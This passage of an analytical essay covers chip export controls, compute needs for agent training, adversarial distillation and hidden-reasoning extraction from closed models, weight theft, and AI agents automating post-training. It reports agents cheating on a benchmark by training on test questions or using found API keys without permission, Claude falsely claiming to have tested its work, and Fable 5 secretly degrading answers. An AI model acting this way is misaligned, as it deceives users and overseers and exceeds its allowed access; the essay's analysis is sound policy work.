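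Adapting an existing model takes far fewer chip-hours. R1's reasoning training, for example, took about 470 times fewer. The table also includes DeepSWE, the Berkeley group's coding agent. The table's last column is based on 757 H100s, the most that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies under the new limit.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 30,000 chips | Time on 757 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
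| Pretraining with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 69 million | 96 days | 10.5 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model | 2.8 million | 4 days | 5 months |
| R1's reasoning training | 147,000 | 5 hours | 8 days |
| DeepSWE's training as a coding agent | 9,200 | 18 minutes | 12 hours |

These times would hold only if DeepSeek's H800s performed as well as H100s and the work divided perfectly among the chips. In practice, small jobs would not spread over 30,000 chips. Even so, a chip limit that makes frontier pretraining hopeless barely slows a developer who already has a base model and wants to turn it into an agent.

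The limit also loosens as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess for the fall in cost, a job that now takes 69 million chip-hours will take about 690,000 in two years. The 757 chips could do that in 38 days. But the leaders gain from the same improvements, so the controls might preserve their lead for longer than they keep any particular capability out of reach.

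Followers who want to match the best agents may need very large clusters for RL as well, if other leading labs run it on the scale that xAI claimed for Grok 4.

### Which chips agent training needs

Training agents with reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, which generates many long attempts at tasks, one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the parameters in use from memory, so memory speed can matter more than processing speed.

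If a 32-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token and stores each in two bytes, the chip has to read 64 gigabytes from memory per token. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100's about 3,350. When generating a single attempt, the H20 can therefore produce up to 62 tokens per second and the H100 up to 52, even though the H100 can do nearly seven times as many calculations per second.

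The H100 regains its advantage if it works on more than about 45 attempts at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them. But it also has to read each agent's growing record separately, which makes fast memory more valuable in long tasks.

A rule based only on total processing performance would let through chips that are poor for pretraining but quite good for agent training. The US seems to have recognised this, since its April 2025 restriction on the H20 also applied to other chips with comparable memory speed, and its H200 rule limits both processing and memory. A developer with few top chips could still use weaker ones to generate the agent's attempts at tasks, and reserve the best for adjusting the model's parameters.

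### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both men had reason to emphasise the shortage, but their companies' efforts to get Nvidia chips are consistent with there being one.

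*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, gives sales figures from the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had a 28% share. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% and Cambricon 5%.

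IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments still rose by about 5%, to two million. But this total counts weak and strong chips equally, so China may have added less computing power than a year earlier. Shipments of graphics processors, which most developers use for training, fell by 26%. Shipments of other AI chips, many of which are better suited to running trained models than to training them, rose by almost 80%. These other chips may still be useful for agent training, which requires models to generate attempts at tasks.

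IDC did not say whether its figures included smuggled chips, and estimates of their number are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A single developer with 140,000 chips could run four clusters of 30,000, but smugglers sell to many buyers.

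In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with scheming to divert about 2.5 billion dollars' worth of technology to China. If the shipments were all AI servers, that would be about 60,000 chips, assuming 40,000 dollars per chip including its share of the server. The case shows that smuggling can be large, but not how large it is overall. The US also blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in November after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted chips to China.

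Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but offers it only as an option. The company has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks and reports of diversion. Congress may add the measure to its annual defence bill in December, according to Reuters.

Renting chips abroad may have mattered more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimated that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The institute expected that share to reach a third by the end of 2027, but the new rule could well prevent that.

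Singh also describes a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed into China. According to The Indian Express, a study of Chinese open models found numerical patterns in their weights that support this claim. Neither the claim nor the study establishes whether the chips were in China illegally or in a rented data centre abroad. In either case, the models' capabilities are weak evidence of what Chinese companies could do with only the chips the US meant them to have.

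The effect of the restrictions is clearer in the size of Chinese training runs than in the performance of Chinese models. According to ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese run used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or about 14 million H100-hours. A cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100s, roughly what xAI had in 2025, could do that in three days. Yet the best Chinese open models trailed American ones by only about four to ten months on most tests. DeepSeek's efficient methods partly explain why the gap was so small, and training on the outputs of American models may also have helped.

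### Whether controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution

The best evidence that the controls preserve a lead is how hard Chinese companies work to get around them. Smugglers would have little business if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's. Yu argues in *China ban on Nvidia chips is not just about a trade spat* that China gains in the long run by relying on its own chips, but he also thinks companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would have kept buying from Nvidia if Chinese regulators had let them. He estimates that giving up Nvidia's chips could delay advanced AI features in China by 18 to 24 months. He bases that estimate on Huawei's loss of Google's Android phone software, which is a loose analogy for training AI models.

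Huawei's growth is the best evidence for substitution. Its shipments nearly doubled in a year, and nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased theirs. Every sale that Nvidia loses gives a Chinese company money and engineers who know its software. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long made this argument, though he also had a commercial interest in selling chips.

Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s complicates the arguments both for and against export controls. If American sales kept China dependent, allowing them should have slowed its switch to domestic chips, but Beijing blocked the imports. American restrictions may have caused this by convincing Chinese officials that the supply was unreliable. But the policy now continues even when Washington relaxes its rules, so allowing exports again may not reverse it. Unlike controls on finished chips, controls on chipmaking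 machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to expand just as Chinese demand for its chips grows.

The controls could slow China for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry later. Whether they are worthwhile depends partly on when dangerous agents become possible. If the first such agents require a frontier training run and are two years away, a temporary lead could be valuable, but if they are ten years away, the current controls might leave the US with less influence when it most needs it.

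### The other states

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and others, placed about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. It covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no other country came close to the United States or China.

Several richer countries have enough chips to train a capable agent from scratch. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. If one project had all of them, it could complete a $10^{26}$-FLOP run in about four months. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400, which would need nearly a year and a half for the same run but less than a month for one the size of DeepSeek-V3. In practice, many scientists share these machines. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea's government and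 companies with more than 260,000 chips.

Chips alone don't guarantee a good model. Swiss universities pretrained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the country's Alps supercomputer and released it in September 2025. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, but Apertus was clearly the weaker model. The Swiss team had also accepted limits on its training data, such as leaving out websites that had asked AI developers not to use them.

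A country can also host many chips without being able to use them for its own models. Southeast Asian data centres have rented much of their capacity to Chinese companies. Under the November 2026 rule, a qualifying American company can receive chips in Malaysia without the new licence, while a Malaysian company generally needs one. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates also need licences unless the US has approved the buyer in advance (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Washington can therefore considerably influence who pretrains large models in these countries.

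Chip export controls have much less influence over who can adapt a base model than over who can train one. Many governments, universities and companies can buy or rent the 64 chips that DeepSWE needed. But they depend on others, chiefly Chinese companies, to publish the base models. A government that wanted to train its own instead would need the large clusters that export controls restrict.

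## 2026: copying closed models through their outputs

A developer with too few chips can save some computing by training its model on a better model's answers. The Stanford-led s1 project did this with 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese rivals of using fake accounts to collect many millions of answers for the same purpose.

### What a student model learns

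In distillation, a developer gives a problem $x$ to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the text it returns, which consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The developer then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a weaker model, the student, to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This makes the student more likely to write each token that the teacher wrote, given the problem and the tokens before it.

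How much the student learns depends on what the teacher's text contains. The answer to an AIME problem is a number of at most three digits, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. The reasoning that led to the answer, called a reasoning trace, may run to thousands of tokens and include approaches that the teacher tried and abandoned. With RL, the student would have to find a good approach by itself, often with only one score per attempt.

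Records of tool use are especially valuable for copying agents. A student model trained only on the file that the tennis club's agent produced learns three names, while one trained on the whole record can learn to look through the folder first, compare the two lists and try something else after an error. It may also learn to save a file in another folder without asking. A provider can hide a model's reasoning, but it can't hide the actions the model requests, because the customer's scaffold has to carry them out.

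A student that has seen only a good teacher's work may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a remedy in which the student makes its own attempts and the teacher rates each token. The rating is

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t),$$

with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. It is low when the student writes something the teacher would probably not have written. This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which providers of closed models mostly keep to themselves. A rival can instead ask the teacher to grade whole answers, or to write new tasks for the student's RL.

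Distillation does not replace the rest of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading labs, points out that the student needs a good base model, and that its ability also depends on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute is available for training.

### Licensed and unauthorised copying

Much distillation is legitimate. Labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train on R1's answers, as Hugging Face did for Open-R1. Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that distillation was "standard practice" among AI companies (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*).

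In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Forum distinguishes this authorised use from the "adversarial" kind, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. The training can be identical in both cases, but in the adversarial kind the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. The accused companies also allegedly hid their identities.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the labs had instead bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

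Moonshot and MiniMax accounted for about 99% of these exchanges. Anthropic said that both wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding and using tools, and that Moonshot was also developing agents that operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

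In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists by company:

| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
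| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

According to Infobae, Anthropic said Alibaba had made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and had used the results to train three versions of Qwen. Z.ai had first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but found its defences too strong and switched to an older model.

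Moonshot and DeepSeek had used another method, forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and training on its answers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Companies short of chips might also forward requests just to keep up with demand, so some of these exchanges may have had little to do with training.

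OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity by more than 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

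Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

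### What outsiders could check

Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't inspect most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA supported the accusations and named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Their support makes the claims somewhat more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on data from the accusing companies.

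Independent researchers confirmed that outsiders could extract hidden reasoning from American models. They also gave open models 90 questions and the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued the reasoning in much the same way as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. That doesn't rule out copying, because a model trained only on Claude's answers might not imitate its reasoning.

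The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. In 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a training set for an Alibaba model. In February 2026 researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of coding agents, then training a smaller model on those plans. NDTV reports that Reuters found many more examples in over 300 documents. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises another Reuters review, which found that researchers linked to China's armed forces had also distilled American models. These documents show that the practice is common, but they don't confirm the numbers in Anthropic's accusations.

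Some accounts behind the resellers probably belong to ordinary users. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Thorbecke that students and professors also use the resellers to reach AI tools they can't buy in China, and that treating every user as a distiller is probably an exaggeration.

### How much hiding the reasoning helps

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI tested what a copier gains from seeing a model's exact reasoning. The company trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One version learned from what customers normally see, which is the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the record of tool use. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then tested both students on cybersecurity tasks.

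After fine-tuning on this material, the student model with exact traces usually did better than the other. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with exact traces was then ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other did better at smaller budgets.

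OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results also show that a copier who can afford RL may do well without the reasoning traces. Still, an advantage at the largest budget could matter greatly for agents, because long tasks such as breaking into a network use a lot of computing.

Customers can also partly recover a closed model's hidden reasoning from the output they see. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct a plausible reasoning trace from a question, its answer and a summary of the reasoning. Student models learned more from these reconstructions than from answers and summaries alone.

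### Defences

Providers train their models not to reveal their reasoning, and use classifiers to check both requests and answers. Providers also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. A single request may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. OKDIARIO reports that by November OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

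In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. At these rates, a campaign of 16,000 requests would obtain about 8,600 reasoning traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Thirty-two traces would be too few even for a project as small as s1, so the improvement could make small campaigns useless if real attackers do no better than OpenAI's automated ones.

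They may well do better, because attackers look for methods a provider has not thought of. OpenAI closed one leak in August after researchers reported it. That month, the security firm Xint found another way to get the hidden reasoning, and OpenAI did not block it until 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

Defences can also harm honest customers. Thorbecke writes that Anthropic hid code in Claude Code to track users' locations, then removed it after people complained about privacy. None of these defences makes ordinary answers useless for training, since customers have to be able to read them.

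### How much of the followers' progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. NDTV reported both views.

Copying can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek found that its 32-billion-parameter model improved far more from training on R1's answers than from reinforcement learning. Zhu Wenjia, who leads later-stage training at ByteDance, also said in December that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much more capable. ByteDance says it does not use such data, even if that means temporarily falling behind rivals. In IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026), Zhu admits that the company is still clearly behind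 OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that avoiding distillation holds ByteDance back, because he also says the American companies have more data and resources.

Fedasiuk (2026), however, in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's breakthrough mainly to DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as the company's own. He expects stopping distillation to slow Chinese progress but not halt it. This seems the most likely outcome, since R1-Zero had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

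Zhu gave two reasons why relying on distillation may stop being worthwhile. Distillation makes it hard to tell whether a team's own pretraining is good, because the copied data improves the model either way. He also expects models' reasoning to become harder to read, and so less useful to copy. A developer that mainly copies would then struggle to overtake the developer it copies from.

If the leading labs had sold only tool-like systems, followers would have had no records of successful agents to copy. They could still have copied the systems' answers and whatever reasoning they could extract, and used the systems to write training tasks and grade their own agents' attempts. So restraint would have slowed followers most in teaching models to act, because they would have had to rely on their own reinforcement learning for that.

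Copying on Alibaba's alleged scale is also expensive. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.5 million, which is more than the computing for DeepSeek's base model cost. Hobbyists can't afford that, but they can download any weights the copier publishes.

### Whether American labs should copy too

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants smaller American labs to distill the leading closed models and publish open ones. He would let them do this as ordinary customers, without stolen credentials or false identities. Tan argues that AI companies shouldn't control what customers do with the answers they buy, especially since those companies trained on other people's work without asking. According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), he thinks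 the worst outcome would be a single company controlling the best AI.

The complaint about unfairness is easy to make against Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of their books (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). But whether the companies deserve protection is a different question from whether more people should have the capability. An American student model with open weights would let people build unmonitored agents, just as a Chinese one does. Tan's plan would reduce dependence on China and on a few American companies, but also make restraint by those American companies less effective.

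Licences could limit this effect. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* suggests that labs sell access for distillation after a delay, with some capabilities left out. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes that labs regularly publish open models that pass independent safety tests, in exchange for legal permission to cooperate against theft and copying. Both plans give defenders time, but dangerous skills are hard to leave out. OpenAI warns that a student model trained only on harmless programming work may learn skills that also help with hacking.

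### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, without a training run. In 2024 Sella Nevo and others at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for weights, based on which attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations.

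The labs' published claims fall well short of level 5. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should protect against most criminals and corporate spies, but did not claim protection against states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but did not claim that the company had reached that level.

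Very large models take a long time to steal over a slow connection. Sending out the 1,000 gigabytes of a model with two trillion parameters would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limit gives its staff more time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't slow an employee who carries the weights out on a storage drive.

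## 2026: AI research assistance reaches developers outside the leading labs

Developers outside the leading labs can also rent AI systems to help them build their own. Premise 2 of the old objection was that everything careful labs make and learn speeds up AI research in general. This was a guess about future software in 2012, but by 2026 researchers could test part of it by giving an agent a model to train and grading the result.

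### Jobs an agent can take over

Turning an open base model into an agent takes *post-training*, the stage that makes a pretrained model useful. Developers collect training data, write and debug the training code, run experiments and test the results. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents this work from start to finish. Each agent received a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no starter code, training data or human help.

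In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The base model solved none of the first 20. Opus searched the web for training data, wrote the training code and added a filter to keep the test problems out of the data. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours with 38% complete. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and fixed a missing file that had stopped the finished model from loading. After one more round of training, the model solved 37.3% of the problems. The job took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in API fees, plus up to $28 to rent the chip.

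Expert teams do much better than the agents. Their official post-trained versions of the four base models averaged 71.5% on HumanEval. Across all seven tests, which also covered mathematics, science, writing and health advice, the official versions averaged 51.1%, compared with 23.2% for those trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The base models averaged 7.5% without post-training, but 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models how to format an answer.

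The agents did best at training models for function calling, the skill of turning a request into a correctly written command for another program, which scaffolds depend on. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google had trained its version for many purposes and the agent had only one, so the scores don't show that the agent is a better engineer. But someone who wants an agent for one kind of task may not need a model that is good at everything.

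*TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, gives newer scores for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the post-training | Average score | Function calling | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 44.8% | 84.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 18.9% |

The untrained model averaged 4.5%. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, did almost as well overall as Opus 4.8. In March the best open-weight agent, GLM-5, had averaged 13.9% over the four base models, well behind Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's zero for function calling may be partly bad luck, because in Rank and colleagues' tests the same agent's scores on that task could differ by tens of points between runs.

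Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that somebody else had already post-trained, or using API keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect the cheating and gave those runs the untrained model's score.

Agents can also improve training code. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a short program in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for a few minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. It can run about 100 experiments overnight on a single chip. Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that agents made 110 changes to Karpathy's code in 12 hours and improved the model without slowing its training. Karpathy claims that a group of agents can work this way on any measure that is "reasonably efficient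 to evaluate" (Fortune, 2026).

Other researchers are trying to make agents better at post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several projects that improve the scaffold, for example by organising the search for data or splitting the work into fixed stages. RSI-Dojo instead generates many post-training tasks and records how agents carry them out, so that developers can train a model on the results. If this works well, an open model could learn the skill itself, and its users would no longer need a specially designed scaffold.

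### Research without a score to improve

In all these tasks, the agent can use a score to check whether a change helped. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when the data fed to a prediction model has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for API use and a separate budget for chips. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

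They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

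Yet the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold also produced a poor paper, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

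Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They released the reviews and many of the logs so others could check their judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The agents' poor judgment matters less to followers than to leaders, because a follower who wants to repeat DeepSeek's recipe already knows that it works and roughly what to do. An agent can often find the missing details, such as the four changes the *DAPO* team had to make, by trial and error. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. In that test they receive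 the paper's code and data, which followers often lack.

### What the labs report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI publish much larger claims about their own research, and outsiders can check few of them. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to an automation index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

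It also gives each new model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold, according to the news site gentic.news. In a separate comparison using real research sessions, the best model proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the bad decisions that Kirgis and colleagues saw, because choosing one good step is easier than noticing after three days that the whole project is failing.

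In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had found such estimates to be unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates the model well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development. In one of its examples, Claude falsely claimed to have tested its work from beginning to end.

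OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed human intervention at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

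### How much faster the whole project gets

Speeding up one part of a project leaves the other parts as slow as before. If an agent makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose agents can do 60% of a project ten times faster, while the rest waits for chips or human decisions. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is $S = 1/(0.4 + 0.06)$, or about 2.2, so a ten-month project takes 4.6 months. Even an infinitely fast agent could only make the project 2.5 times faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic encountered this when human review of Claude's code became the bottleneck.

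The same formula helps to compare leaders with followers. Suppose a follower's less experienced staff need 12 months for the work that takes a leader's staff six, and its smaller stock of chips makes the rest take nine months instead of four. If both then use the same agent, and it does the first part equally fast for either of them, the times are:

| | Work the agent can do | Chips and decisions | Total |
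|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no agent | 6 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Leader with agent | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Follower, no agent | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Follower with agent | 0.6 | 9 | 9.6 |

The follower's lag behind the leader shrinks from 11 months to five because the agent makes up for the follower's lack of expertise. The remaining five months have other causes, so a better agent would hardly shorten them. OpenAI likewise expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Export controls on chips could therefore become more effective as research agents improve, at least against developers who have to pretrain their own models.

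Leaders also get better tools earlier. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, while the public did not get Fable 5 until June. A leader that can finish a project in 4.6 months might be more than halfway through before its followers can buy a comparable agent.

Heavy use is expensive too. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its models, but a university group has to pay API prices or use an open model.

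Research agents probably help followers most in reproducing what leaders have already done, since the method is known and the work is mostly engineering. At the frontier, these agents help leaders more, because leaders have the chips and the people who can choose what to try next. Someone who wants a moderately capable unrestricted agent only has to reproduce what leaders have already done.

### Selling agents or only advice

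The labs sell research agents, so their customers already have agents. Anyone who uses Codex to post-train a model has one before the training starts. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the average user spends 20 hours a week with the program. Premise 2 therefore matters mainly to people who want an agent without the provider's limits, or a better one than they can buy.

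If the labs had sold only tool-like advisers, outsiders would have had to carry out each step themselves, and the extra work would have depended on the job. In the Gemma example, copying 104 steps by hand at two minutes each would take about three and a half hours, which is tolerable when most of the job is waiting for training runs. Karpathy's method would be harder to run this way, because somebody would have to stay up all night to start a new experiment every few minutes.

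If advice alone made the follower's 12 months of work three times faster, the project would take 13 months. It would take 21 months without help and 9.6 if the follower worked as fast as the leader does with an agent, so advice would save about 70% of the time that an agent would. If advice made the work only one and a half times faster, the project would take 17 months and the share would be 35%. None of these experiments measured advice alone, so nobody knows which figure is closer. But premise 2 requires only that tools speed up research somewhat, and an adviser that can debug training code or suggest a better experiment would do that.

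If the leading labs had held back, their models would also have given worse advice, because the labs would not have trained them with RL on long coding tasks. But any customer with a scaffold could have automated the copying, unless the provider detected it.

### Withholding research help

Anthropic already refuses some help with AI research. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it backed up its ban on developing competing models by adding classifiers for what it calls frontier LLM development, such as building pretraining systems, coordinating training across many chips and designing AI chips. Anthropic explained in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", which is almost the same as premise 2.

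At first Fable answered such requests but deliberately gave worse answers, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users objected strongly, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Fable now passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Secret limits are harder to get around, because a user who doesn't know about them has no reason to try another model. But they also prevent researchers from telling whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because Claude sabotaged it.

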